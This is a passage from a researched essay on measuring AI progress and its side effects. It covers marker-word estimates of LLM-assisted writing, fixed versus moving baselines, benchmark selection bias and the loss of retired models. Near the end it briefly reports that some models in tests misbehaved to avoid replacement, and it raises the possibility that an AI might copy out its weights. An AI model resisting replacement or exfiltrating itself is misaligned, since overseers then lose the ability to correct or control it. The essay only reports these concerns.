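
Nobody can observe m directly, but it can't exceed 1. Therefore

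β ≥ (p − q) / (1 − q) ≥ p − q

Kobak and colleagues used the last term as their lower bound. The middle term is always at least as large, and Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) used it in their update, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. In December 2025, for example, the word "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts, when 33 percent was expected. The last term gives a bound of 17 percent, and the middle term gives 0.17 / 0.67, or 25 percent. They then chose a set of marker words large enough that almost every AI-assisted text should contain at least one. That brings m close to 1, and they treat the result as an estimate instead of a lower bound.

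The new method puts AI use in 2024 at 31 percent of abstracts, more than double the earlier figure, and 52 percent of full papers. By December 2025, the figures are 68 percent of abstracts and 89 percent of full papers. The two studies used different collections, with the newer one covering 1.2 million open-access papers, but Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference in estimates mainly to the simple gap, which underestimates AI use.

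A longer text gives an author more chances to use AI and a model more chances to use a marker word. To correct for length, Holzwarth and colleagues took random 255-word passages from each part of a paper. At the end of 2025 they found signs of AI in 68 percent of discussion passages and 32 percent of methods passages.

The researchers also tested the method on simulated papers with known answers, and its estimates were within 2 percentage points every time. But the simulation supplied the human word frequencies directly, so it tested the algebra and not the projection, where an error is most likely. The formula magnifies such errors. For one set of marker words, 83 percent of papers contained at least one of the words in 2022, and 95 percent did in 2025. If the share among purely human papers stayed at 83 percent, AI helped with about 71 percent of the 2025 papers. If that share rose to 87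 percent, the estimate falls to about 62 percent.

### Checking the words against other evidence

One way to test the projection is to apply it to years when the true answer was zero. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, did this with nearly 400,000 Korean abstracts. In years before ChatGPT, the method produced a false excess of up to 2.2 points for single words and 2.9 for sets of words. For the first eight months of 2026, Lee found a much larger excess of 33 points in sets of words. Lee also applied the formula of Holzwarth and colleagues to the same period and got 72.1 percent. The 33-point figure serves as a floor, while the 72.1 percent figure is a best guess that depends on more assumptions.

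Changes in what researchers study could also explain part of the shift. Lee had three AI models sort the Korean markers and kept only the words all three classed as style, which left 14.7 of the 33 points.

Surveys offer a check that doesn't depend on vocabulary. In one from mid-2025, over 70 percent of researchers and other professionals reported using AI for help with writing, not far from the 77 percent of full papers that Holzwarth and colleagues estimate for that year. Another check is to compare articles that disclose AI help with those that don't. *Lexical Diffusion* did this for a single ophthalmology journal and found more AI-associated words in articles that disclosed AI help with the writing, but no detectable difference in a control set of ordinary academic words.

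None of this shows what the AI did. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) treats its word counts as evidence of changing language, not as direct proof of how authors use AI. The same word may appear in an abstract whether a model wrote the whole abstract or only corrected its grammar.

### When people and models change their words

The lower bound holds only if human writers don't pick up the words that models overuse, and some do. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for these words in unscripted podcasts, where speakers can't paste in a model's text. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology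 podcasts, the use of "delve" rose to about 44 percent above that estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in podcasts, but left open whether AI had caused it.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When people later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58 percent of the time and the other synonym 23 percent.

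If authors write the way these people speak, some of the excess words in abstracts were chosen by humans, though probably only a small share for now. The 44 percent rise in speech is far smaller than the 28-fold excess of "delves" in abstracts, although podcasters and biomedical authors are different people. Kobak and colleagues also expect people picking up AI vocabulary to have a much smaller and slower effect than direct AI use. Still, this borrowing makes the estimate of AI use too high, and the error will grow as people read more AI text.

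Markers can also disappear while AI use continues, which pushes the estimate down. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked word frequencies in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. "Delve" and "intricate" became less common from April 2024, just after researchers had publicly named them as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant", which is also unusually frequent in ChatGPT's output, kept rising, perhaps because it is too ordinary to arouse suspicion. The fall began before OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4o, in May, so Geng and Trotta think that authors were deleting the words or choosing outputs without them.

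The words that models favour have since changed. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for "delve" than the early models had, and in Lee's Korean abstracts the leading markers of 2025 were replaced by others in 2026. Holzwarth and colleagues still use a list of 379 words drawn from 2024. If authors move to models that favour other words, the list will miss some of those words, and the resulting fall in the count could be mistaken for a fall in AI use.

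### What cannot be recovered

Libraries still hold text from before November 2022, but it can't show how people would be writing now if AI had never arrived. Ratcliffe could use old peregrine eggs as a baseline because a healthy egg's shell should have been about as thick in 1967 as in 1930. Scientific English changes even without AI, and Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that projecting the 2018–2022 trend forward in a straight line becomes less reliable each year.

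Recent papers written without AI help would be a better comparison, but few remain. By the estimate for December 2025, about one paper in nine showed no sign of AI help. These papers also aren't representative, because AI use is much lower in English-speaking countries. Their authors have also been reading AI-assisted prose for three years.

Skills are harder to reconstruct than prose because most work leaves only a finished product. A hospital that kept its old scans and what doctors first concluded from them could measure how well doctors performed before AI by comparing those conclusions with what the patients turned out to have. A software company with only its old programs can't tell how long each one took or how many mistakes the programmers caught while writing it. Testing people who have never used AI is a poor substitute, because there are fewer of them every year and they probably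 differ from everyone else in other ways.

The models themselves can also be lost. Many AI models are hosted, meaning that they run on a company's computers and users reach them over the internet. If the company deletes such a model's weights, only saved outputs remain. Researchers can still count the words in those outputs or mark the answers against a new standard, but they can't find out how the model would have handled a task that nobody gave it, or whether it would have given the same answer twice. Museums had kept the eggs, so Ratcliffe could take a measurement that the collectors had never thought of. Saved outputs are more like the Key West photographs, from which McClenachan could measure a grouper's length but not learn what it had eaten.

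## Choosing the reference date and keeping the method constant

Anyone who starts a record of AI today can save what earlier testers lost, such as the exact model and its full answers. But even a complete archive can mislead if people compare new results with those from an unsuitable date, or if the testing methods change along with the models. Weather services and ecologists have dealt with both problems for decades.

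### Speed and distance

Suppose a quantity Q starts at a and rises by b a year, so that after t years Q(t) = a + bt. Comparing it with its value m years earlier gives

Q(t) − Q(t − m) = bm

There is no t in the result, so the gap stays the same however long the rise goes on. Compared with the fixed date t = 0, the gap is

Q(t) − Q(0) = bt

which grows every year.

Epoch's index gained 12 points in the ten months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, a rate of about 14 points a year. At that rate, comparing the best model with the best one from six months earlier would always show a gain of 7 points. Comparing it with a fixed baseline would show a gain of 14 points after one year and 70 after five.

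A moving baseline shows how fast something is changing, so it is good for noticing acceleration. If the pace doubled, the six-month gain would double too. But measuring the total change since a given date requires a fixed baseline. This is why people who judge the weather by recent years, as the study of tweets found, can miss decades of warming.

Measurement error makes the difference worse. Epoch's interval for GPT-5 Pro extends about 1.5 points either side of its score. If two scores have independent errors of that size, the margin on the gap between them is 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, and an index rising 14 points a year takes eight weeks to gain that much. A company that released a model every six weeks could truthfully report no clear improvement each time and still gain 14 points in a year. Adding up separately measured steps is less precise than a direct comparison. Over 17 steps, the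 margin on the total would be 2.1 × √17, or almost 9 points, but it would stay at 2.1 if testers compared the last model directly with the first. However, any error in a fixed baseline affects every later comparison, so the baseline is worth measuring most carefully.

### Two baselines for the climate

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, uses both kinds of baseline. Its climate normals are 30-year averages, partly because only 30 years of data were available when that length was first recommended (WMO, 2017).

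Climate normals indicate what weather to expect and provide a benchmark for measuring change. A single reference period can't serve both purposes well when the climate is warming. Someone who used temperatures from 1961–1990 to estimate energy demand for 2023 to 2025 would probably get it wrong, but long-term change is harder to measure if the baseline keeps moving. In 2015 the WMO therefore decided to update the standard normals every ten years instead of every thirty, and to keep 1961–1990 as a fixed reference for long-term change. Annual updates would have made the normals even better for prediction, but many countries would have found them impractical.

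The standard climate normal is a baseline that moves forward ten years at a time. The midpoint of 1991–2020 is the start of 2006, so if warming is steady, the gap between current temperatures and the normal grows from 15 years' worth of warming at the start of 2021 to 25 years' worth at the end of 2030. It then drops by ten years' worth when the next normal takes over. Measured from the midpoint of 1961–1990, the gap grows without these drops and had reached 50 years' worth by the start of 2026.

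People can mistake such a drop for a change in the climate. WMO's *Recueil par l'OMM des normales climatologiques standard pour la période 1991-2020* (2021), a letter to national weather services, warns that fewer years may count as "warmer than normal" after an update even though warming has not slowed. It urges the services to state which normal each product uses and to publish the date of each switch. It also recommends keeping the 1961–1990 reference "in perpetuity" unless there are compelling scientific reasons to change it.

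WMO uses a second fixed baseline, 1850–1900, for the temperature targets of the Paris Agreement. The year 2020 was about 1.2°C warmer than that baseline, according to WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* (2021). Having two fixed baselines does little harm because they differ by a constant, which scientists can add to convert one result into the other. They can therefore use a well-measured period as their main reference even if the change began earlier.

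### Copying the practice for AI

AI testers could likewise publish two comparisons, one against a recent baseline for people choosing a model and one against a fixed baseline. Without the fixed baseline, anyone asking how much has changed since 2023 has to piece together an answer from old reports.

The main objection to a fixed reference date for AI is that benchmarks become saturated, unlike a thermometer, which can measure any summer. A fixed date therefore works only if the old models still run or statisticians can link the old tests to new ones. AI also lacks the common standard-setter that weather services have, and companies choose their own comparisons. With two official baselines, a company could quote whichever made its model look better.

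These are reasons to label every comparison and preserve old models, but neither is a good reason to give up the fixed baseline. At 14 points a year, though, updating the recent baseline every ten years would be far too slow, and every six months seems more sensible. AI testers also don't need a 30-year average to smooth out good and bad years, because they can run a model snapshot many times in the same month and average the results.

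March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, is an obvious fixed date, but some results for the original snapshot are already missing. It might be better to choose a main reference date for which testers can still document everything, and keep March 2023 as an earlier baseline for long-term comparison, as the WMO does with 1850–1900. Records of people's unaided performance need a separate date, from before the workplace adopted AI.

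### Start years that reverse a trend

The start year can even determine whether a population seems to be growing or shrinking. Collins, Böhm and Collen (2020), in *Choice of baseline affects historical population trends in hunted mammals*, estimated past numbers of eight North American species from fur harvests recorded by the Hudson's Bay Company and the Canadian government. They used a model that fisheries scientists developed to estimate fish stocks from catches.

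The median change across the eight species was a 15 percent decline between 1850 and 2009, but a 4 percent increase between 1970 and 2009. Four species, the Arctic fox, bobcat, polar bear and beaver, had increased since 1970 but declined since 1850. A population that fell from 100 in 1850 to 82 in 1970 and then recovered to 85 by 2009 would match both medians. The figures depend on the model, because nobody counted the animals in 1850, but even perfect counts could show a decline from one start date and an increase from the other.

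AI capability has only risen, so the start date is unlikely to reverse the trend, but it does change the apparent speed. Epoch's best score rose about 11 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, with a rate of 10 points a year up to GPT-5 and 14 after it. All three figures are correct, so testers could report whichever is most convenient. To prevent this, they should commit to a start date before seeing the results and publish the whole series so readers can try other dates.

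### Ninety years of plankton

The Continuous Plankton Recorder is a torpedo-shaped metal box that merchant ships tow on their normal routes. Seawater flows through it and leaves plankton, the tiny organisms that drift in the sea, on a moving roll of silk. Specialists later cut the silk into sections, each covering about ten nautical miles, and count the plankton under a microscope. Alister Hardy conceived the device in the early 1920s to help explain why fish catches varied, and a ship first towed one from Hull to Bremen in September 1931. According to *A Laboratory in a box* (Hélaouët, 2024), Hardy wanted it to be simple, robust and cheap, and the design has hardly changed since.

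The Continuous Plankton Recorder (CPR) survey is a little less constant than its age suggests. According to Skinner and Johns in *The Continuous Plankton Recorder Survey*, it stopped during the Second World War, and its standard methods date only from 1958. The ships that tow the recorders also got faster. Jonas, Flinkman and colleagues (2003), in *CPR sampling*, found that higher speeds had not changed the sampling depth or how the mechanism worked, though less water may have flowed through at the very highest speeds. Plankton clogging the silk also reduces the flow, but correcting for this did not change the estimates for large areas.

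The recorder almost always catches less plankton than nets hauled up vertically at the same place, but it shows the same seasonal cycles and generally agrees with the nets about good and bad years. An instrument that is always wrong in the same way can still measure change. WMO gives the example of a thermometer at a clifftop lighthouse, a site that would fail its standards. If the thermometer has stayed there for 100 years and nothing else has changed, its readings are probably consistent. AI testers should likewise be reluctant to abandon a clumsy old test just because they can now write a better one.

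The survey's staff also record how they took each sample. *Continuous Plankton Recorder database* (Stevens, Richardson and Reid, 2006) lists the ship's name and average speed, the identification numbers of the equipment and the name of the person who did the counting. Later researchers can therefore check whether one person counted differently from the rest. The AI equivalent would be a log of the model snapshot, the instructions and tools it received, the computing power it could use and the version of the grading software.

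Keeping the samples has been just as useful. Funding cuts in the late 1970s led the survey to stop identifying fish larvae by species. *A Resolution to the Blue Whiting (Micromesistius poutassou) Population Paradox?* describes how specialists returned to the archived larvae in the late 2000s and identified those from around the British Isles. Other researchers have searched the archive for plastic, which nobody had in mind in 1931. A model's full answers are also worth keeping, because researchers may later want to study something in them that nobody measured at the time.

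### Running old and new side by side

No method can stay the same forever, because equipment wears out and software stops working. The rule for changing an instrument is to run the old and new ones side by side, on the same material, before retiring the old one. The average difference between them over that period is the correction:

d = average of (new reading − old reading)

Testers can then subtract d from later readings to put them on the old scale.

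If three models score 40, 50 and 60 with a benchmark's old grading software and 46, 56 and 66 with the new version, the difference d is 6. If the next model scores 71 with the new software, that is equivalent to 65 on the old scale, 5 points above the best earlier model. Testers who had switched without scoring any models with both versions would have compared 71 with 60 and reported an improvement of 11 points. The models scored with both versions should include weak and strong ones, in case the new software raises scores more for one kind than the other.

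The plankton survey is now adding a camera and other sensors that fit inside the traditional sampler. These instruments record data from the same water as the silk, so researchers can compare the two methods directly. By early 2024 the survey was using the new version on three routes, from Liverpool to Dublin, from Tromsø to Svalbard and from Iceland towards Newfoundland.

Consistency sometimes requires ignoring better data. An automatic weather station takes readings all day, but if the human observer it replaced took them only at 9:00 and 15:00, WMO prefers averages that still use only those two times. Similarly, if early AI models had one attempt at each question, testers should keep reporting a one-attempt score even after they start allowing ten. Some measurements are very hard to combine, such as wind speeds estimated by eye and those measured by instruments. In such cases it is more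 honest to begin a new series.

### The insect traps of Krefeld

In western Germany, the Entomological Society Krefeld caught flying insects in Malaise traps, tent-like nets that funnel insects into a bottle, and weighed the catch. In *More than 75 percent decline over 27 years*, Hallmann, Sorg and colleagues (2017) analysed the results from 63 nature reserves and found that total insect weight had fallen by 76.7 percent in 27 years.

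The traps and procedures were standardised, but the locations varied. The society had only one year of data for 37 of the 63 sites, so much of the comparison is between different places. If the later sites happened to be poorer insect habitats, the decline would look too steep. Hallmann and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 26 sites that had data from more than one year and found a decline of 76.2 percent, so the change of sites is unlikely to explain much of the result.

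The cause of the decline is harder to settle. According to the University of Würzburg, the ecologist Jörg Müller noticed a surprising number of insects in forests and meadows in the spring of 2022 and began to wonder about the reported losses. He and others reanalysed the Krefeld data in *Weather explains the decline and rise of insect biomass over 34 years* and concluded that unusual weather, during the trapping and earlier in the insects' lives, could explain both the decline and a more recent rise.

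The original team disagreed in Hallmann, Jongejans and colleagues (2025), *Weather anomalies cannot explain insect decline*. Mühlethaler, Köthe and colleagues (2024), in *No recovery in the biomass of flying insects over the last decade*, had also found no recovery when they used the same trapping and weighing methods in 21 German reserves in 2020 and 2021. Several of them also signed the reply to Müller, so they weren't neutral, but the shared method lets anyone check their catches against the earlier ones.

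The traps could show that insects had declined, but not why. To separate possible causes, researchers also need records of changes in other things, such as weather and farming. Flies also tend to dominate the catch, and *Are Findings of Key Insect Metrics Generalizable Across Different Taxa* warns that a fall in total weight may be a poor guide to other groups of insects. An AI model's overall score can likewise rise because the model improved, because testers gave it more computing power, or because it got much better at one kind of task.

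### Sites that were full at the start

Ecologists often begin a study where animals are plentiful, which gives them enough to study. But numbers fluctuate, and a site with unusually many animals this year will probably have fewer next year even if the species is doing fine. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Fournier, White and Heard (2019), in *Site-selection bias and apparent population declines in long-term studies*, simulated 20 plots whose populations fluctuated independently around a stable level, and repeated this 10,000 times. The estimated trends centred on zero when they picked two plots at random, but when they picked the two with the most animals in the first year, they found more declines than increases, even after 100 years. The false declines were steepest in short series.

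A rough calculation shows that the effect can be large. Suppose the plots average 1,000 animals with a standard deviation of 200, as at the start of the simulation. The two fullest of 20 plots will average about 1,330. If half of any excess carries over from one year to the next, those plots will average about 1,160 a year later and 1,010 after five years. A researcher who monitored only them would report a decline of almost a quarter, even though the species' total population had not fallen.

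To see whether this happens in practice, Fournier and colleagues took 346 real vertebrate populations that had declined and removed the first ten years of each series. If the starting years had been unusually good, the remaining decline should be weaker. It was weaker in 65 percent of cases, against 50 percent expected by chance. The same pattern would appear if the 1960s and 1970s were worse for wildlife than later decades, which is possible, though Fournier and colleagues know of no reason to think so. They don't dispute that many species really are declining.

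They recommend choosing sites at random where possible, or at least adding some random sites to those chosen for abundance, and always reporting how the sites were chosen. McClure and Rolek (2023), in *Pitfalls arising from site selection bias in population monitoring defy simple heuristics*, caution against relying on the simple rule of never choosing sites for their abundance.

The bias also works in reverse. If researchers begin monitoring a species because it has become rare, they may start in an unusually bad year and later mistake an ordinary rebound for a recovery.

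### Questions that models got wrong

AI benchmarks can have this reverse bias, because their designers often select questions that current models fail. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, name two examples, HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, whose designers filtered out questions that the best models of the time could answer. Such selection makes models look worse compared with people, and some of the later improvement is then due to chance.

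Suppose a designer writes 1,000 questions and tries them on one model. The model always gets 400 right, always gets 300 wrong, and has a 50 percent chance on each of the other 300. On average it will fail 450 questions, made up of the 300 it always gets wrong and 150 of the uncertain ones. If those 450 become the benchmark, the model's official score is zero. But if the designer runs the same model again, it will get about 75 of the 150 right and score 17 percent without having improved.

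In general, if p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, its expected score on a second try is

sum of p(1 − p) / sum of (1 − p)

where both sums run over all the questions the designer tried. Keeping only questions that the model fails three times in a row reduces the false gain in this example to about 6 percent.

A different model may gain even more, because the designer didn't select the questions for its weaknesses. If it was as good as the first model on the original 1,000 questions but its mistakes were unrelated, it would score 55 percent on the benchmark. Real models tend to share weaknesses, so the usual effect is probably smaller. Still, someone who saw the first model score zero and the second score 30 percent might report a breakthrough when the two were equally good.

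Designers can remove luck by running the original model again and using the new score as its baseline. To detect a different model's advantage, they also need some questions that they chose without looking at any model's answers. Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 software tasks, each taking a person between 1 and 30 seconds, before seeing any AI attempts. The tasks were so easy that the researchers could also use them to test models from before 2023, which would have failed almost everything on a benchmark designed to be too hard for the models of 2025.

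## Keeping old AI models in running order

Researchers can give an old model a new test only while someone can still run the model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after releasing it. After that, outsiders will need a special arrangement with the company to run new tests on it. An archive could prevent this loss of access, but it has to hold more than the weights, and someone has to keep it working.

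### What to keep

When someone sends a question to a hosted model, the hosting company's software adds instructions, converts the text into numbers and runs the model on them. It may then filter the answer or pass it to other programs. A change in any of these steps can change the result, so testers who want to repeat the whole process need eight things.

| What to keep | What it does | Why it matters |
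|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn an input into an output | Without them, nobody can ask the model anything new |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into tokens, the short pieces that the model reads | With the wrong tokenizer, the model receives a scrambled question |
| Inference code and numerical precision | Run the calculation, with each number rounded to a set precision | Coarser rounding saves memory but can alter answers |
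| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the user's question | Different instructions can change how the model answers and what it refuses |
| Sampling settings | Control how randomly the model picks each token and how long it may continue | A short limit can cut off a correct answer |
| Tools and surrounding software | Let the model search, run programs or edit files | The model may fail because a tool has changed |
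| Filters | Block some questions and answers | Without the original filters, the model may seem more willing to help than it was for its users |
| Raw outputs | Preserve the full answers | Researchers can grade them again or look for something new |

Sampling settings are becoming harder to hold constant. The best known is temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely token. Testers often set it to zero to make answers more repeatable. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed this setting in October 2026 from the newest version of its API, the interface other programs use to reach its models. Google had deprecated the setting in July. A 2024 test procedure that requires a temperature of zero therefore won't run unchanged on the newest Claude models. Testers can make a fair comparison between old and new models by also running the old ones at their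 default settings while they still can.

The tools that models use change too. In May 2026 Google released an AI agent that edited a file by rewriting all of it. The September version replaces only the chosen lines, using a tool with a different name, and Google scheduled the May version to shut down in early October. A tester who connected an older model to the new tools might mistake the model's unfamiliarity with them for a lack of programming skill.

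A time limit in testing software can produce a false finding. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) measured how consistently AI models identify the parts of a set of written instructions. An early version concluded that models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were inaccessible. Sarkar later noticed that the testing software cancelled any request after 60 seconds, although many models reason for longer than that before answering. The time limit is the most likely cause of the failures, but Sarkar can't confirm this because the host has since dropped the models.

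Sarkar then tried 11 current models with two output limits, 1,500 and 8,000 tokens. Eight failed to give a usable answer within the lower limit but succeeded with the higher one. Anyone who recorded only the scores from the lower limit would have badly underestimated those eight models.

The study was still usable despite its errors because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs. Sarkar could use them to repeat most of the analysis and to check the answers for accuracy, which the original consistency measure did not capture.

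An archive also needs to be tested. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers and found persistent gaps in the code, software versions and instructions that other researchers would need. Some papers had badges certifying that their materials were available, but a badge did not guarantee that the materials worked. The best test is to have someone who didn't build the archive start the model from it and try to reproduce the saved answers.

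### How quickly models disappear

In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers published between 2022 and March 2026 for the names of AI models. They found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models. In 42 percent of these, the company had retired the model by the time the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years.

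Only 2.9 percent of mentions were of a model already retired when the paper appeared, but the figure varies widely between models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was available from June 2024 to October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after its retirement.

The overall figure of 42 percent is probably too low by now. Wolfrath and colleagues counted GPT-4o, the second most common model, as having no retirement date, but OpenAI has since announced that two GPT-4o snapshots will shut down on 14 January 2027. If every mention of GPT-4o fell within two years of that date, the total would rise to 56 percent, though some of the papers are too old to count. The team used one of those two snapshots to pick out the model names. GPT-4, the most common model and the obvious baseline for March 2023, was due to shut down on 23 October 2026.

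Hosts can drop models even faster when the weights are public. Sarkar ran the main tests on a single commercial service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the service had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models named in the study, including four of the eight in the main comparison. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so a researcher with enough hardware could still run them, but would have to guess the precision and software the service had used.

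A request to a retired Claude model produces an error, so testers at least know that the model is gone. Google often redirects requests for its retired models to newer ones. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and since 8 October it has answered requests for that model with Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, the same will happen to Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December, only nine weeks after Google introduced it as its most capable model.

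Redirecting requests to another model keeps customers' software working, and Google announces when it does this. But a script that tests "Gemini 3.7 Flash" every month would now record another model's scores under the old name, and the graph would show an old model suddenly improving. Testers should save any version number returned with an answer and check it against the one they requested.

Companies usually announce a retirement in advance, which gives testers a last chance to run the old model beside its replacement. Most software developers don't use it. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) estimates that 82 percent of open-source projects that switched away from retired models did so after the shutdown date. Longer notice seems to help. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for one product, only about 13 percent of projects switched late, although the extra work of replacing that product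 may also have encouraged planning. Professional testers are presumably better organised than the average open-source project, but they would still be safer running a standard set of tests in the week a model comes out than relying on the notice period.

### Stored weights and usable models

Storing a model is much cheaper than offering it to the public. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the models that Sarkar could no longer reach, has 671 billion weights. At two bytes each, they would take up 1.3 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. But a computer has to hold them all in fast memory to answer questions at a useful speed, and a public service must keep such computers ready even when nobody is using it.

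In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of any it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models, users' attachment to particular models, the possible welfare of the models, and the risk that a model might misbehave to avoid replacement, as some did in tests.

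The commitment does not mention tokenizers, system prompts or the software that runs the models. Anthropic wants to be able to make old models available again, so it will presumably keep most of these, but it hasn't said so. The commitment also doesn't give researchers any right to use a stored model, or cover what would happen to the weights if the company closed.

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still choose the model on the company's website. Researchers can apply for API access, which the company intends to grant liberally.

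Anthropic kept Opus 3 available partly because many users and employees loved its character, and has not promised to do the same for other models. It has since retired Claude Opus 4 and, after only fourteen months, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For its current models, it guarantees about a year of service from release and at least 60 days' notice. Keeping a favourite is generous, but a collection of favourites would be a poor sample of AI's history, just as the fish on Key West's trophy boards were a poor sample of those on the reef.

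OpenAI's published retirement policy covers notice periods but does not mention keeping weights. When GPT-4 left ChatGPT in 2025, Altman wrote that the company would keep its weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians, according to TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. That is encouraging, but the statement covers only one model and leaves open who would count as a historian and when they could use the weights.

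OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most models unless safety or compliance requires less, yet it announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated computers that run a model after its shutdown date, but they have to negotiate this with OpenAI's sales team. This is the closest thing to an archive that OpenAI offers. The company also planned to close its evaluation product on 30 November 2026, so testers who built their procedures on it have to move them too.

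Google describes the models it has retired from its cloud service as "permanently deactivated", and its page on the subject does not mention weights either. This may mean only that customers can't use the models. Google could keep copies without announcing it, but outside researchers couldn't plan a long-term study around them.

### Who should keep old models running

After OpenAI withdrew its model text-davinci-003, nobody could resubmit the prompts from a study that Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich had published. In *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history* (2024), they argued that companies have a reasonable interest in restricting outdated models, but that research across versions needs to continue.

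vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost* describes their proposals. Governments could make sure that developers face no penalties for offering outdated models. Companies could start up an old model on request, with the user paying the cost. A public body or another third party could host many old models together and benefit from economies of scale. Companies could also publish the weights.

Cost is a good argument against keeping every model permanently available. Anthropic says the expense rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. But a researcher who needs an old model for three days doesn't need it to be permanently available, and a few reference models a year would be enough for long-term comparison. The essay on vale.rocks objects that fees would exclude people who can't afford them, and that a company could refuse access to a journalist investigating it. Public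 grants could cover the fees, and an independent panel could decide on applications, though companies would have to accept its decisions.

Trade secrets are a serious obstacle to publishing an old model's weights, because competitors might still learn something from them. Secrecy is a much weaker objection to running the model on request, because if it stays on the company's own computers, users see only its answers, as they did when it was on sale.

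In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom objects to Anthropic's promise on safety grounds. Companies sometimes learn what a model can do only months after releasing it. A stored model might turn out to be capable of helping people build biological weapons, and someone might steal its weights, or an AI might copy them out. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should not have committed to keeping everything.

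An exception for extremely dangerous models seems sensible. It would rarely affect a fixed baseline, since a thief in 2026 would gain little from a model from 2023 when better ones are free to download. But a company shouldn't be able to invoke the exception on its own, because it might want to destroy evidence that a model had behaved badly. One of Haggstrom's readers suggested keeping a dangerous model offline in a high-security facility for a limited time so that safety researchers could study it.

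Weak incentives are harder to deal with. An old model can embarrass its maker, and customers who stay with it aren't buying the new one. The essay on vale.rocks expresses doubt that legal change is likely or that a shared host could cover its costs. It may be right about the market, but libraries and museums don't cover their costs either. Governments that want to know how fast AI is changing could fund a small collection of old models, or buy new models only from companies that provide access to their old ones.

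Open-weight models could serve as public references without waiting for any of this. Several institutions can each keep a copy and calculate its checksum, a short code derived from the entire file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one weight. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using such models for work that must remain reproducible and archiving the weights alongside the paper.

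Open-weight models are most valuable as controls. If testers run a downloaded model every time they test a hosted one, and the downloaded model's score changes, the change must come from their own software, questions or grading. Open-weight models can also serve as anchor models, which keep scores on the same scale when the tests change. They can't replace closed models, because the most widely used models have mostly been closed. In the biomedical papers, open-weight models accounted for only 12 percent of mentions.

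### Checking that a hosted model has not changed

Outsiders can't calculate a checksum for a hosted model, because they never receive the file. They can only ask it the same questions again and see whether the answers have changed more than chance would explain.

Suppose a model answers 70 percent of 500 questions correctly. If testers treat a second run as an independent sample, the two scores must differ by about 5.7 percentage points before they can call the difference statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level:

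1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.057

A fall from 70 to 66 percent would therefore pass unnoticed. But this calculation allows for the possibility that one run happened to get easier questions, which can't happen when both runs use the same 500. It is better to match the answers question by question and look only at those that changed. Let b be the number of questions that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. If the model hasn't changed, b and c should be about equal, and

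z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

should usually lie between −1.96 and 1.96. If 30 answers went from right to wrong and 10 went the other way, the score has fallen by 20 questions, which is 4 points. Then z is 20 / √40, or 3.2. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 comparisons. Statisticians call this McNemar's test.

The test can still miss a change if gains and losses cancel. If 25 answers got worse and 25 got better, z is zero even though 50 answers changed. Testers can catch this by running the questions several times on the first day to learn how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. If two runs on that day typically differ on 20 questions, a later difference of 50 suggests that something has changed.

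This normal variation has to be measured separately for each model, because a threshold suited to one can be useless for another. When Sarkar sent identical requests repeatedly, the average overlap between a model's answers ranged from 39 percent for the least consistent model to 96 percent for the most consistent.

A monthly check also needs protection against false alarms. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. Before announcing that a company has changed a model, testers should repeat the check with fresh runs and make sure their open-weight control has held steady.

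*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti, 2026) shows why the cause of a change in test results needs to be identified carefully. Over 18 months, the researchers repeatedly asked four GPT models to predict the band gaps of materials, using the same prompts and test materials each time. Band gap affects how well a material conducts electricity. GPT-4's typical error differed from its average by up to 9 percent, and GPT-4o's by up to 43 percent.

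Venugopal and colleagues trace the large jump to a change in OpenAI's service on 20 November 2024. OpenAI lists a GPT-4o snapshot with that date, so the tests may have moved to a new snapshot. The smaller variations could be partly random. The study is good evidence that a product name is a poor baseline, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI secretly altered a dated snapshot.

### Testing under old or new conditions

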